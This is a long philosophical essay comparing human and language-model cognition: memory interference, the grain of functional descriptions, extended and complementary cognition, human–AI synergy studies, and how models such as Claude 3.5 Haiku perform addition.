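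Imitation seems unlikely to explain the fan effect, because the names in Cao and colleagues' longer experiment were invented and people rarely write down which false pairs they have mistaken for real ones. A more general mechanism is a better candidate. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*, explain that when a system handles many items at once and builds them from reusable features, items that share more features should interfere more. This would predict that both people and models mix up pairs. The similarity in mechanism is real but loose, and many other systems would share it.

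### What kind of memory each one is

The evidence about a model's weights supports little more than calling them "memory" in Rupert's generic sense. The weights are the most obvious candidate for something like human long-term memory, because the same weights store many facts and change through learning, but these experiments hardly test them. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) comes closest. There, new pairs in the context had to compete with associations from training, and stronger competition made the model separate its representations of the paired items more. This shows that the weights can affect new learning in the context, but not how the weights themselves learn and forget. A proper test would train a model's weights on one list of couples and then on the list of remarriages, and compare how fast the model learned the second list and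 forgot the first with how fast people do.

Like human memory and unlike a notebook, a language model's context suffers from interference and mixes up facts that share parts. But it holds far more than human working memory, doesn't fade with time, and should not show the human generation effect. Parts of some theories of human memory seem to extend to it, such as global matching for the fan effect and perhaps CMR for continuing a sequence, but no one has extended any one theory to the context as a whole. There is therefore some reason to expect findings about confusable facts to carry over from humans, but little reason to expect this of findings about capacity or delay.

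For external stores, the answer depends on how the store finds entries. A store that looks up exact labels is very close to Otto's notebook, and Rupert's case against the notebook applies to it almost unchanged. A store that searches by similarity can confuse entries, as human memory does, but its designers could reduce this interference by changing the search, so it is still optional in the way Rupert described. The figures for DPR and HippoRAG apply only to the stores. A product that uses its weights, its context and a store together for months might remember in ways that none of them does separately, but none of these experiments tested such a product.

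## How detailed a functional description should be

A person and a language model can both take in a list of words and repeat it on request. They share this function if it is described only as recalling the list, but not if the description also includes forgetting words as the minutes pass, which only the person does. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the two have "the same function" depends on how much detail the description includes. Philosophers call this level of detail the grain of a functional description, which is coarse when it includes little detail and fine when it includes more.

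Rupert's dilemma about notebooks depended on how detailed a functional description should be, and so does much of the disagreement about AI. The choice is easy to abuse. Someone who wants to say that language models understand can leave out every detail the models lack, and someone who wants to deny it can keep adding human details until the models no longer qualify. A level of detail therefore needs a justification other than the conclusion it gives about AI. For instance, it might classify people and animals sensibly, or pick out something psychologists need in their explanations.

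### One instruction at four grains

Suppose you read a woman a shopping list of eggs, milk, bread and apples, then say, "Repeat that without the milk." She answers, "Eggs, bread, apples." We would ordinarily say that she understood the instruction. We can describe what she did at four levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

An input-output description covers only what goes in and what comes out. Given a list and a request of this sort, the system replies correctly, and it does so for other lists and other simple requests too. The woman and a current language model both fit this description, and so would a giant look-up table with a ready-made reply to every request.

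A description of general organization adds states inside the system. One state carries the information about what is on the list, another carries what the speaker wants, and together they produce the reply. Each can also contribute to other replies. If you asked the woman whether she had heard "bread", the state about the list would lead her to say yes, and a different request about the same list would lead to a different reply. A language model fits this description if its internal states are related in this way. Its replies are evidence of this but don't prove it.

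The next degree of detail is the particular algorithm, roughly the middle of David Marr's three levels of analysis. The woman might go through the list one item at a time, compare each with "milk" and say it if it doesn't match. A language model may well use a different algorithm, because attention lets it compare "milk" with all the items at once. A man who pictures the whole list and mentally crosses out a word also uses a different algorithm from the woman's.

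The most detailed of the four descriptions adds human timings and errors. The woman takes longer with longer lists, tends to forget items from the middle, and may say "milk" by accident because she has just heard it. Almost nothing except a person would fit this description, and even some people with unusual memories wouldn't.

| Grain | The woman | The man with another method | Language model | Look-up table |
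|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General organization | Yes | Yes | If its states are related in the right way | No |
| Particular algorithm | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Human timings and errors | Yes | No | Probably not | No |

A more detailed description doesn't always tell us more about the inside of a system. An engineer could add delays and errors to the look-up table until they matched the woman's exactly. The table would fail to fit the most detailed description only because that description also includes her internal organization and algorithm.

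Each of the four descriptions is useful for some purpose. Someone buying a voice assistant may care only about input and output, while psychologists use timings and errors to work out which procedure people follow. But the fact that a detail is worth studying doesn't show that understanding requires it.

### Block's look-up table

Ned Block designed an imaginary machine to show that having the right inputs and outputs is not enough for intelligence. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party comes across as a sensible person, and they store the list in the machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would handle the shopping list perfectly. Block thought it had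 no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses "psychologism" for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, and one could still be intelligent and the other not. More conversations would not reveal which system was unintelligent, because it would have a reply ready for those too.

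Nobody could build the table of conversations. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10<sup>60</sup> different strings of 20 words, and the Earth contains about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. Even if one string in a million made sense, the table would need more entries than the Earth has atoms. We might reasonably distrust our intuitions about something so far from anything real. We might also doubt that the table's behaviour fully matches ours, since it has no way to detect changes in its surroundings, such as rain starting.

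But we can see what the machine lacks without relying much on intuition. Nothing in it is about milk. Its entry for a list of milk and eggs is separate from its entry for a list of milk and jam, and if you delete one, the other still works. If the woman forgot what milk was, she would make mistakes about shopping lists, recipes and coffee. The machine has no states that contribute to many different replies, which the description of general organization requires. This sets a minimum level of detail for a functional description, and the reason for it would apply equally to a creature made of flesh.

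Language models have far too few weights to be machines like Block's, so they must reuse their parts. That doesn't show the reuse is of the kind understanding requires.

Functionalists accused behaviourists, who define mental states by input and output, of attributing minds to things that have none. Block argues in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalism has the same problem, even though it adds internal states. His best-known example is the population of China, organized so that the whole nation meets the functional definition of a mind. Philosophers mostly use this example to ask whether the nation would feel anything, but we can ask whether it could understand an instruction without settling that question.

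### The Martian intuition

A functional description can also be so detailed that it excludes minds merely for being unfamiliar. Mark Sprevak's "Martian intuition" is that a creature could have a mind even if its body and the details of its psychology both differed from ours. In the passage Wheeler quotes, Sprevak says a Martian might learn and react at different speeds, its pain might fade at a different rate, and even its memory and perception might be connected differently.

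If this is right, understanding in general can't require human timings and errors, and it probably can't require a particular human algorithm either. A Martian who repeated your list correctly by some unfamiliar method would still have understood you. Because memory and perception are connected differently, a description of general organization also can't simply copy the layout of the human mind.

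Rupert rejects the intuition for memory, if "memory" is supposed to name a natural kind. But we can support a fairly coarse functional description by considering unusual people. Wheeler extends his example of the woman without the generation effect to other human quirks. Most of us are prone to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, but someone who never fell for it would still make predictions. Someone who didn't make the usual mistakes in the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle with cards, would still draw inferences. This argument depends only on how we would classify such people, so it doesn't require any verdict on machines.

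But such cases show less than they seem to. In *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Wadham examines Clark's use of Martians to defend the claim that Otto's notebook holds his beliefs. Whenever an opponent names a feature of Inga's memory that the notebook lacks, Clark imagines a creature that lacks the feature but still remembers, which shows that memory doesn't require it. Wadham objects that Clark assumes a difference matters only if it involves a feature that is individually necessary for memory. Clark relies on common-sense functionalists, who define mental states by everyday psychology, and they deny this.

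The objection is a good one. Losing any one hair doesn't make a man bald, but losing nearly all of them does. Similarly, a system might still remember if it lacked any one feature of human memory, but not if it lacked most of them. So the Martian intuition gives us no reason to ignore a long list of differences between people and language models just because each one would be harmless alone.

### Sprevak's dilemma

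Sprevak used the Martian intuition against functionalism and extended cognition together. His main example, which Milojević (2013), in *Functionally Extended Cognition*, quotes, involves a program that calculates dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years into the future. The argument goes as follows:

1. Martians could have minds even if their psychology differed from ours in detail, so a functional description of the mind has to be coarse enough to include them.
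2. Your desktop computer contains the calendar program, but you have never run it.
3. A Martian could have a process in its head that uses the same algorithm and that it has never used either. On the coarse description, this process is part of the Martian's mind.
4. By the parity principle, it makes no difference whether a process is inside or outside the head. So the program on your desk is part of your mind.

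Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. We could block it at the third step by choosing a finer grain, but that would exclude Martians. Keeping the coarse grain means including almost any software within reach. Either way, Clark and Chalmers can't keep the moderate position they wanted, on which Otto's notebook is part of his mind but an unused program isn't. Their conditions on the notebook, such as Otto's easy access to the information, don't solve this problem. Wadham explains that Sprevak answers each condition with another imaginary creature, just as Clark does with his opponents. Wadham thinks Sprevak therefore makes the same mistake as Clark, treating each condition as relevant only if it is individually necessary.

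Wheeler places the error in the third step. Sprevak takes the program on the desk, which we agreed was not cognitive, imagines it in a Martian's head, and calls it cognitive, although only its location has changed. But if a change of location can't stop something being cognitive, it can't make something cognitive either. The original intuition that Martians can have minds doesn't imply that everything in a Martian's head is part of its mind. Some of the glial cells in our own heads hold neurons in place and feed them, and we don't count that as thinking.

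Wheeler thinks the program lacks functional integration, meaning that it isn't connected to the owner's other cognitive states and processes in the right way. It is an isolated application that the owner would have to find and learn to use. A program just as isolated inside a Martian's head would not be part of the Martian's mind either. Similarly, if developers connected a calculator to a language model but the model never called it, the calculator would contribute nothing to the model's understanding of arithmetic.

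Wheeler notices that our judgement changes if we start with the Martian. We then tend to imagine that the calendar process developed alongside the creature's memory and reasoning, and it seems natural to count it as cognitive. This helps his reply, because counting a desktop program as cognitive would seem less absurd if the program were equally well connected to its owner's thinking. It also shows that we should rely little on intuition alone in either case.

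There are independent reasons to require integration. Functionalists have always defined mental states partly by their relations to one another, and the requirement leads to the right conclusion about glial cells. But it doesn't specify how much integration is enough. For example, we would need to know whether it would make a difference if the owner of the program consulted it every week, and why.

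### Who chooses the grain

Milojević reports Walter's more general objection that we must already know which features are essential to cognition before we can find a level of detail at which Otto's notebook and Inga's memory match. If we knew those features, we could check the notebook for them directly and would not need the parity principle. Milojević proposes describing the role that information plays in a system, for example whether it is constantly available and whether the person automatically accepts it, but concedes that this also requires a theory of which functions are cognitive.

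Mark Rowlands thinks the argument between Wheeler and Rupert ends in stalemate for a similar reason. Wheeler says Rupert begs the question when he builds the details of human memory into the standard. Rowlands replies that Wheeler does the same when he leaves them out. Wheeler tries to break the stalemate with the woman who lacks the generation effect. Her case favours a coarser grain than Rupert's, but because she lacks only one feature, it can't show how much coarser the grain should be.

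Wheeler also denies that the coarser grain is always the right one. Any cognitive system arguably has to cope with new cases and, when damaged, get worse gradually rather than fail all at once. Neural networks tend to have both abilities because of how their many small units affect one another. To explain how these abilities arise, we need a finer description than we would give of an older AI program that uses symbols and rules. Clark calls this approach "microfunctionalism".

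A language model is a neural network, so it could fit a very fine description of this sort and still not match human timings and errors. We therefore have to decide which details matter as well as how many. Microfunctionalism is based on the details that explain flexibility, which is a reason for choosing them, but there is no similar reason to think that understanding an instruction depends on the tendency to say "milk" by accident.

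### States of another type

Sprevak assumes that if Martians have minds, our definition of belief has to be loose enough for them to have beliefs. Shea (2018), in *Functionalist Interrelations Amongst Human Psychological States Inter Se, ditto for Martians*, separates two questions that Sprevak treats as one, namely what makes something a psychological state at all and what makes it a belief.

Functionalists define belief partly by its relations to desire, perception and intention, and they define those states partly by their relations to belief, so the definitions come as a set. A Martian whose states related to each other differently could have its own set of states, which might not include beliefs or desires. Board games are a rough comparison. A chess piece is a bishop because of how it moves among the other pieces. Draughts has no bishops, but we can accept that it has pieces without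 loosening the definition of "bishop".

Psychologists might find that human beliefs are directly available to consciousness, or that people form them by deliberate judgement. On Shea's view, we could include these facts in a definition of human belief without denying that Martians have minds. The view also avoids Sprevak's conclusion about extended minds. What Otto writes in his notebook may not relate to his desires and perceptions as human beliefs do, and it isn't related to any Martian's states, so it may belong to neither set. The unused calendar program seems to belong to neither set for the same reason.

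We can treat an AI system in the same way that Shea treats Martians. Suppose that a language model has an internal state carrying the information that milk is on the list. When researchers alter this state, the model's answers to many different questions about the list change together, in ways that also depend on the question. That would be good evidence that the model has the general organization that Block's machine lacks. But the state might disappear at the end of the session, have no connection to perception, and change when a user asks the model to play a different character. These differences might mean that the state is not a belief of the human type.

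If belief were our only category, we would have to stretch it to include this state or else say that the model had no psychological state there. Shea's distinction lets us say that the model has a state of its own type, and then investigate what states of that type do. This is compatible with Chalmers's proposal to look for "generalized" attitudes in AI systems, since a broader kind could include both human beliefs and the model's states.

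The distinction doesn't tell us what makes a state psychological in the general sense, so we still have to choose how detailed that definition should be. We would also have to test a detailed definition of human belief on people before using it to exclude machines. If it required deliberate judgement, for example, it might exclude the beliefs of infants and many beliefs that adults pick up without thinking. Anyone who made an exception for these cases but not for a language model would need to explain why.

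### Two arguments for minds in language models

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a cautious version of the claim that language models have mental states. It considers two arguments against this claim. The first is that a model's apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down when the task changes, and the second is that the behaviour can be explained without mentioning mental states. The paper concludes that neither argument conclusively rules out all mental states, and that our everyday practice of attributing them gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to models, provided that we can understand these in metaphysically undemanding terms. It recommends more caution about attributing consciousness.

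We can call such undemanding mental kinds lean. To have a lean belief, a system needs only a state that guides its behaviour roughly as beliefs do, whatever the state is made of and whether or not the system feels anything. This idea has support from outside AI, since we explain what people do by their beliefs without knowing how their brains work, and many of us do the same with dogs.

Everyday practice is weak evidence for a lean kind over a richer one. Until recently, nearly everyone we talked to had both the behaviour and a human brain, so we never had to decide which of them the word "belief" depended on. Kim's imaginary records of green jade had the same weakness, because they covered only one of the two minerals. A lean kind must also exclude Block's machine. If we would stop saying that a system has beliefs once we learned it was a look-up table, then its internal organization was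 already relevant to whether the word applied. The best version of the position therefore describes general organization as well as behaviour, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on what researchers find inside it.

Cappelen and Dever argue for a bolder conclusion:

1. Language models answer questions, make suggestions and follow instructions.
2. Answering a question involves knowing or believing something, and acting on an instruction involves an intention.
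3. So language models have knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

They present the behaviour as evidence of mental states and don't claim that mental states consist in it. So Block's machine doesn't refute them, just as a wax apple doesn't show that we usually fail to recognize fruit by looking. But it does create a problem for the first step. If "answering" means only producing a suitable reply, then Block's machine answers questions too, and answering doesn't imply belief. If answering already requires belief, we can't establish that a model answers questions just by watching it.

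Cappelen and Dever can reply that we don't inspect people's brains before we say that they have answered us. That is true, and a language model at least has too few weights to be Block's machine. Their argument therefore gives some support to the view that models have states that play part of the role of belief.

How much more it supports depends on the connections in the second step. These come from the way we talk about people, so Cappelen and Dever didn't invent them to favour machines. But we have tested them only on people, and they may not all hold for a system organized differently. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had done a sum, its answer didn't describe the method it had used. We therefore can't infer from a model's answer to such a question that it knows how it did the sum. This doesn't show that Haiku has no beliefs, since people misdescribe their own thinking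 too. But if Shea is right, such connections are part of what makes a state a belief, so we have to check each one in the model. If many of them fail, the model's behaviour could still be evidence of psychological states, but not of beliefs like ours.

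## Cognitive systems built from unlike parts

Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto's notebook is part of his mind because it does the same job as Inga's memory. Defenders of a second argument for extended cognition think a person and a sheet of paper can form one cognitive system because they do different jobs. For example, most people who tried to multiply 347 by 86 in their heads would lose track of the intermediate results. They can manage it with pencil and paper, even though the paper only stores those results.

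### What paper adds to a brain

In 1991 Merlin Donald contrasted engrams, which are memory traces in the brain, with exograms, which are external symbols such as maps, musical scores and written words. As Sutton explains in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, exograms typically last longer than engrams, hold more and transfer more easily between media and settings, and people can retrieve and manipulate them in more ways. Engrams may well blend and interfere with one another, and on some theories each use subtly alters them.

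Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue from differences like these that there can be no cognitive science of processes that cross the body's boundary. Sutton draws the opposite conclusion. According to his complementarity principle, the outside parts of a cognitive system don't have to work like the inside parts, and can contribute more by working differently. Because our own memories are unstable, we benefit from records that stay as we left them. He treats Otto, whose notebook does just what a brain could have done, as a special case.

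One of Sutton's main examples is Evelyn Tribble's study of the Globe theatre. Shakespearean companies put on a new play about every two weeks, and between 1594 and 1597 the actor Edward Alleyn had to learn about 71 roles, more than 50 of them new. The actors had no copies of the whole play, only scripts with minimal cues and a large sheet, probably hung on a wall, that listed entrances but not exits. Scholars had wondered how anyone could perform from so little written material. Tribble argues that the layout of the stage, the company's routines and the actors' trained habits supplied what the documents left out.

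Menary (2007), in *Cognitive Integration*, puts more weight on what people do with outside resources. He argues that manipulating these resources is itself a cognitive process, and that people follow norms when they do it. Someone multiplying on paper, for instance, has to keep the digits in columns and shift the second row one place to the left. Menary also rejects the parity principle, because he thinks it assumes a thinker who is already complete before the notebook is added.

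The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In some tasks, a brain and an outside resource work closely together, and each does something that the other does badly or can't do.
2. Parts that work together in this way form a single system, and this system performs the task.
3. If the task is cognitive, so is the system, and the outside resource is part of it.

None of these steps requires the parts to be alike, so Rupert's predictions that a notebook wouldn't show negative transfer or the generation effect are no objection here. If anything, they support the first step, because a record free of interference is useful to a forgetful brain.

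### Belonging to a system and belonging to a kind

Two things can be parts of one system without being members of one kind. The heart and lungs work together as a system, with the heart pumping blood and the lungs adding oxygen to it. Neither can do the other's job, and nobody would expect findings about heart valves to hold for lungs.

The word "cognitive" can blur this distinction. Calling the paper cognitive may mean that it is part of a system that thinks, or that it does the same kind of thing as the person. The argument from complementarity supports at most the first claim. The person and the paper carry out the multiplication together, but the paper doesn't itself multiply, and it doesn't remember as she does.

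The argument therefore does little to show that AI systems think as people do. If it succeeds, it gives us a reason to call some AI processes cognitive, but that reason rests on how they differ from human ones. One could accept the argument and still hold that human and machine processes belong to different cognitive kinds.

But complementarity doesn't prove that the parts differ in kind, since they may differ only in what they know. Couples who prompt each other's recall have complementary memories, yet both partners have ordinary human memory. Sutton himself allows that other people's memories can serve as our exograms, and he warns against assuming that everything inside the head is fluid and everything outside it fixed.

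Adams and Aizawa also object that brains coupled with various tools would form too "motley" a collection for any significant scientific theory. The distinction between systems and kinds answers part of this objection, because physiologists have good theories of the circulation even though its organs are very different. It doesn't answer the worry that a person with a slide rule may have little in common with a person with a diary. Sutton replies that geologists and historians explain particular cases without general laws, and that we will have to wait and see whether there are patterns across such systems. This is reasonable, but until someone finds those patterns, we have no reason to treat "person plus tool" as a projectible category.

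### A person working with an AI system

Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, writes that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources. He thinks recognizing this should change how we see the threats and promises of AI. His claim is about the systems people form with their tools, so it is compatible with either view of whether AI and human cognition are the same kind.

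A language model contributes more actively than paper does. If a woman uses one to help write a letter, it may produce a sentence she would not have thought of, and her edits affect what it produces next. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for this sort of process in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*. They place it between creation that a person steers from within and extended processes that bring in outside resources.

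The model could also write the whole letter without her. If its processing is cognitive, it may be cognitive whether or not she takes part, and she and the model may be better described as two thinkers than as one system. If complementarity were our only reason for calling the processing cognitive, we would have no reason to call it that when the model worked alone.

Experiments can partly answer whether people and AI systems make up for each other's weaknesses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person does better with AI than alone, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, measured both by combining results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI. They found clear augmentation, with people using AI scoring 0.53 standard deviations higher than people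 without it (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61, from 1,955 comparisons). But people using AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (0.18 to 0.52 lower, from 171 comparisons in 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself).

AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks, and the results varied a great deal between experiments. But Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of studies, mostly of older, non-generative AI. In those studies, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

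In the 2024 data, the outcome depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The pair did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, presumably because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

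Some of this may be due to how researchers design the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 2024 data and found that participants typically had a single session and never learned whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no such feedback, the human and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range includes no gain. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

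In the 2026 data, dividing a task between the person and the AI was associated with better results. Defenders of complementarity would expect this, but the comparison was exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Different strengths or different kinds

Even a large gain from working together would not show a difference in kind. Two radiologists with the same training can do better together than either does alone if they tend to miss different tumours. Berger and colleagues say that synergy is well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgments. This suggests that people and AI systems make partly different mistakes, as any two people also do.

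The absence of a gain doesn't show that people and AI are the same cognitive kind either. The person may have had something different to offer but no way of telling when it was needed. Some very different partners also achieve synergy almost automatically. For example, a person with a pencil nearly always outperforms either one alone, because a pencil does nothing by itself.

A more informative test would compare a person's gains from an AI system with her gains from another person of equal skill. If she consistently gained more from the AI, its mistakes would probably resemble hers less than another person's do. Researchers would still have to find out why, since unusual mistakes might come from unusual training rather than from a different way of thinking. The averages that Vaccaro and colleagues report aren't based on this comparison, so they are evidence about relative strengths and how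 well people use advice.

### An AI system working with a calculator

A language model can also need help from another system. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding, for example, would not be enough for thirty-digit numbers. But developers can connect a model to a code interpreter, which runs code and returns the result. The model works out which numbers to add from an ordinary sentence, which the interpreter can't do, and the interpreter adds them exactly. If the code fails, the model can read the error message, revise the code and try again.

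If a person and her paper form one cognitive system, it is hard to see why a model and an interpreter wouldn't, unless the model's part in the task isn't cognitive. The parts would still be very different, because the model learned its methods in training, while the interpreter follows exact rules that programmers wrote.

The same reasoning applies if we give one calculator to the woman who carries the 1 and another to Haiku. On their own, the two add by different methods. With calculators, each reads the question, enters the numbers and reports the result, while the same type of device does the adding. The two combined systems may therefore belong to one kind of adder, and someone who found a rounding error in that type of calculator could expect it to affect both. But this wouldn't make the woman and Haiku more alike. Whether people and AI add in the same way could therefore depend on whether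 we compare them with or without their tools.

### Whether the unlike part is cognitive

Critics of extended cognition can accept nearly everything in the argument from complementarity. Adams and Aizawa say they agree completely with Sutton's principle, and deny only that it shows the mind is extended. Michael Wheeler, who agrees with Sutton that cognition can be extended, nonetheless argues in *Breaking the Waves* that the differences between brain and paper leave us free to keep the embedded view that Rupert prefers, on which the paper merely helps the brain think. He thinks the embedded view should be our default, because cognitive scientists have had so much success by looking inside the head.

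To show that the paper is a cognitive part of the system and not just a useful one, we need more than close cooperation between the parts. A cook and an oven also depend on each other, and nobody thinks the oven is part of the cook's planning. We need a standard for what counts as cognitive that applies equally inside and outside the head, which philosophers call a mark of the cognitive. Wheeler sees it as a development of the parity approach. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, argues that a good one would answer all the main objections to the extended mind.

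Clark doubts that a scientific mark of the cognitive could be neutral, because scientists would base it on the examples they started with, which are mostly brains. Wheeler's counterexample is the physical symbol system. Newell and Simon meant this idea to describe what happens in the head, but it might also fit a brain working with written symbols. Wheeler claims only that a standard developed for brains need not exclude everything else, not that this one is right.

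The choice of standard for what counts as cognitive makes a large difference to AI. A code interpreter rearranges symbols according to their structure, so it would be at least a natural part of a physical symbol system. Adams and Aizawa's standard requires a process to use representations whose meaning doesn't derive from anything else, such as our conventions, and to work in the specific ways that psychologists have found in people. An interpreter would fail both requirements. The second would also exclude any AI process that worked differently enough from ours, so an AI process could not be both cognitive and of a very different kind.

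A broader standard would allow this, but a machine process and a human one that both met it would share at least one broad category, even if they belonged to separate kinds within it. How much we could learn about one from the other would depend on what the standard required. If it required only the ability to store information, we would learn little, since even a filing cabinet can do that.

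## Which level of description settles the kind

A cash register, a person who carries the 1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku can all add 36 and 59 and get 95. Whether they do the same thing depends on how we describe them. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe anything that processes information, and he used a cash register to explain them.

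The computational level describes what problem a system solves and why it solves that problem. Marr explained why a cash register adds prices by pointing to what we expect when we shop. We expect the order of the items not to affect the total, which Ku and colleagues repeat, and we expect a free item to leave the bill unchanged. Addition meets both expectations, but multiplication fails the second because a single free item would reduce the whole bill to zero.

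The algorithmic level covers how the system represents numbers and which steps it takes. A cash register that uses decimal digits can add from right to left and carry, but one that used Roman numerals would need different steps. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as gears in an old register and transistors in a new one. Marr pointed out that a child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the supermarket's register, although the child uses neurons and the register uses wires.

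| Level | The woman | Cash register | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Adding | Adding | Adding, or predicting the next word |
| Algorithm | Digit by digit, carrying | Digit by digit, carrying | Estimate and last digit in parallel |
| Implementation | Neurons | Gears or transistors | Computer chips |

If the algorithm determines the cognitive kind, the woman and the cash register belong to the same kind and Haiku belongs to a different one. If the hardware determines it, a modern register belongs with Haiku. Marr meant his levels to help scientists explain a system, and they give us no basis for deciding which level a cognitive kind depends on.

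### How people add

The column method breaks a sum of any length into sums of two digits and a possible carry. But the woman still has to get 15 from 6 and 9, and people do this in several ways. Most adults remember it. Many children count on from the larger number, and some people go through 10 by moving 1 from the 6 to the 9. The psychologist Robert Siegler found that a single child often uses several methods, and sometimes solves the same sum differently on another day.

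If a different algorithm were enough to make a different cognitive kind, this child's ability would change kind from one day to the next. Hardly anyone would accept that. If recalling, counting and carrying all belong to one kind, then anyone who claims that Haiku's cognition differs in kind from people's has to point to more than a different algorithm.

The differences still matter. Siegler showed in 1987 that when researchers averaged children's solution times over all their methods, the children seemed always to count on from the larger number, although they did so for only a minority of the sums. Predicting how long a child will take requires knowing which method she is using. It seems best to treat the methods as narrower kinds within a broader one.

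Something must still unite the methods in the broader kind. In a person, they draw on the same knowledge of numbers, and she can use one to check another. If she remembers 6 plus 9 as 14 and then gets 15 by counting, she will notice the conflict. It may therefore be better to compare her whole repertoire with the model's than to compare carrying with whichever method researchers happened to trace in Haiku.

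### How language models add

Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's method through "features", patterns of internal activity that they label by what activates them. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorized table and leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

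That table entry also became active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer, 1995, is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same part of the model therefore helps it add even when nobody has asked for a sum. This is good evidence that the model has a general ability to add and not just a stock of answers to school exercises.

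Other models use a more geometrical method. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described how three mid-sized models, including the early open model GPT-J, represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. In its simplest form, the helix places the number $n$ at

$$\left(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

The first coordinate records the number's size, and the other two record its position on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. If $T$ is 10, all numbers ending in 6 share one position. The models combine circles with several periods.

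Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock because we ignore complete turns of the hour hand. On the circle with period 10, 36 sits at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of 95. Interventions on the helix affected the models' addition and subtraction, so it seems to be part of the mechanism. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI systems, describes a similar "addition module" in a language model. For 6 + 8, the module works in parallel on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and gets remainders of 0, 4 and 4. These results are consistent, because an even number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4.

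The complete turn that disappears from the circle is the 1 that the woman carries to the tens. Haiku's exact path drops it too, and the estimate makes up for the loss. Haiku's exact path might even be a rotation described more coarsely, but this is only a guess, because the two studies examined different models with different techniques. Networks also differ in how they add. A small network trained only on addition is closer to the column method because it handles each digit separately, but it works on the digits in parallel.

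We can't learn much about Haiku's kind from its claim to have carried the 1. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features active, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. They suggest it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. But Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that people also invent accounts of their own thinking. In experiments on "choice blindness", people explain choices they never made. Dehaene and Naccache think human introspection is genuine but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thought. The woman can report carrying because it is slow, but she could say little about how 15 came to mind.

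### Whether a shared problem is enough

A problem limits how it can be solved. Ku and colleagues compare this with flight, where the laws of aerodynamics apply to every bird, whether it flaps or soars. The tens digit of a sum depends on whether the last digits add up to more than 9, so anything that adds correctly must account for this somehow, unless it has stored every answer. The woman and the register do it by carrying, and Haiku does it with its estimate. We could have predicted before anyone looked inside Haiku that it would have some way of doing this.

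But we can predict only a little about a system from the problem it solves. Knowing that a system adds doesn't tell us how long it takes or what mistakes it makes. Shapiro made the same objection about eyes. A kind defined only by the problem would also include a look-up table of sums.

It is also hard to say which problem a language model solves. We can say that Haiku's problem is to add 36 and 59, but its pretraining adjusted it to predict the next token of a text. McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that this training should affect how models perform even on tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. They expected models to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with only one correct answer, where likelihood should be irrelevant.

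Bayes's rule shows why:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \propto P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The last term is how common the answer is in general. It makes no difference to a system that can rule out every answer but one. But suppose a model has to count 29 letters and is slightly unsure. If its evidence favours 29 over 30 by two to one, but 30 is ten times as common in text, then 30 comes out ahead by five to one. (These numbers are invented.)

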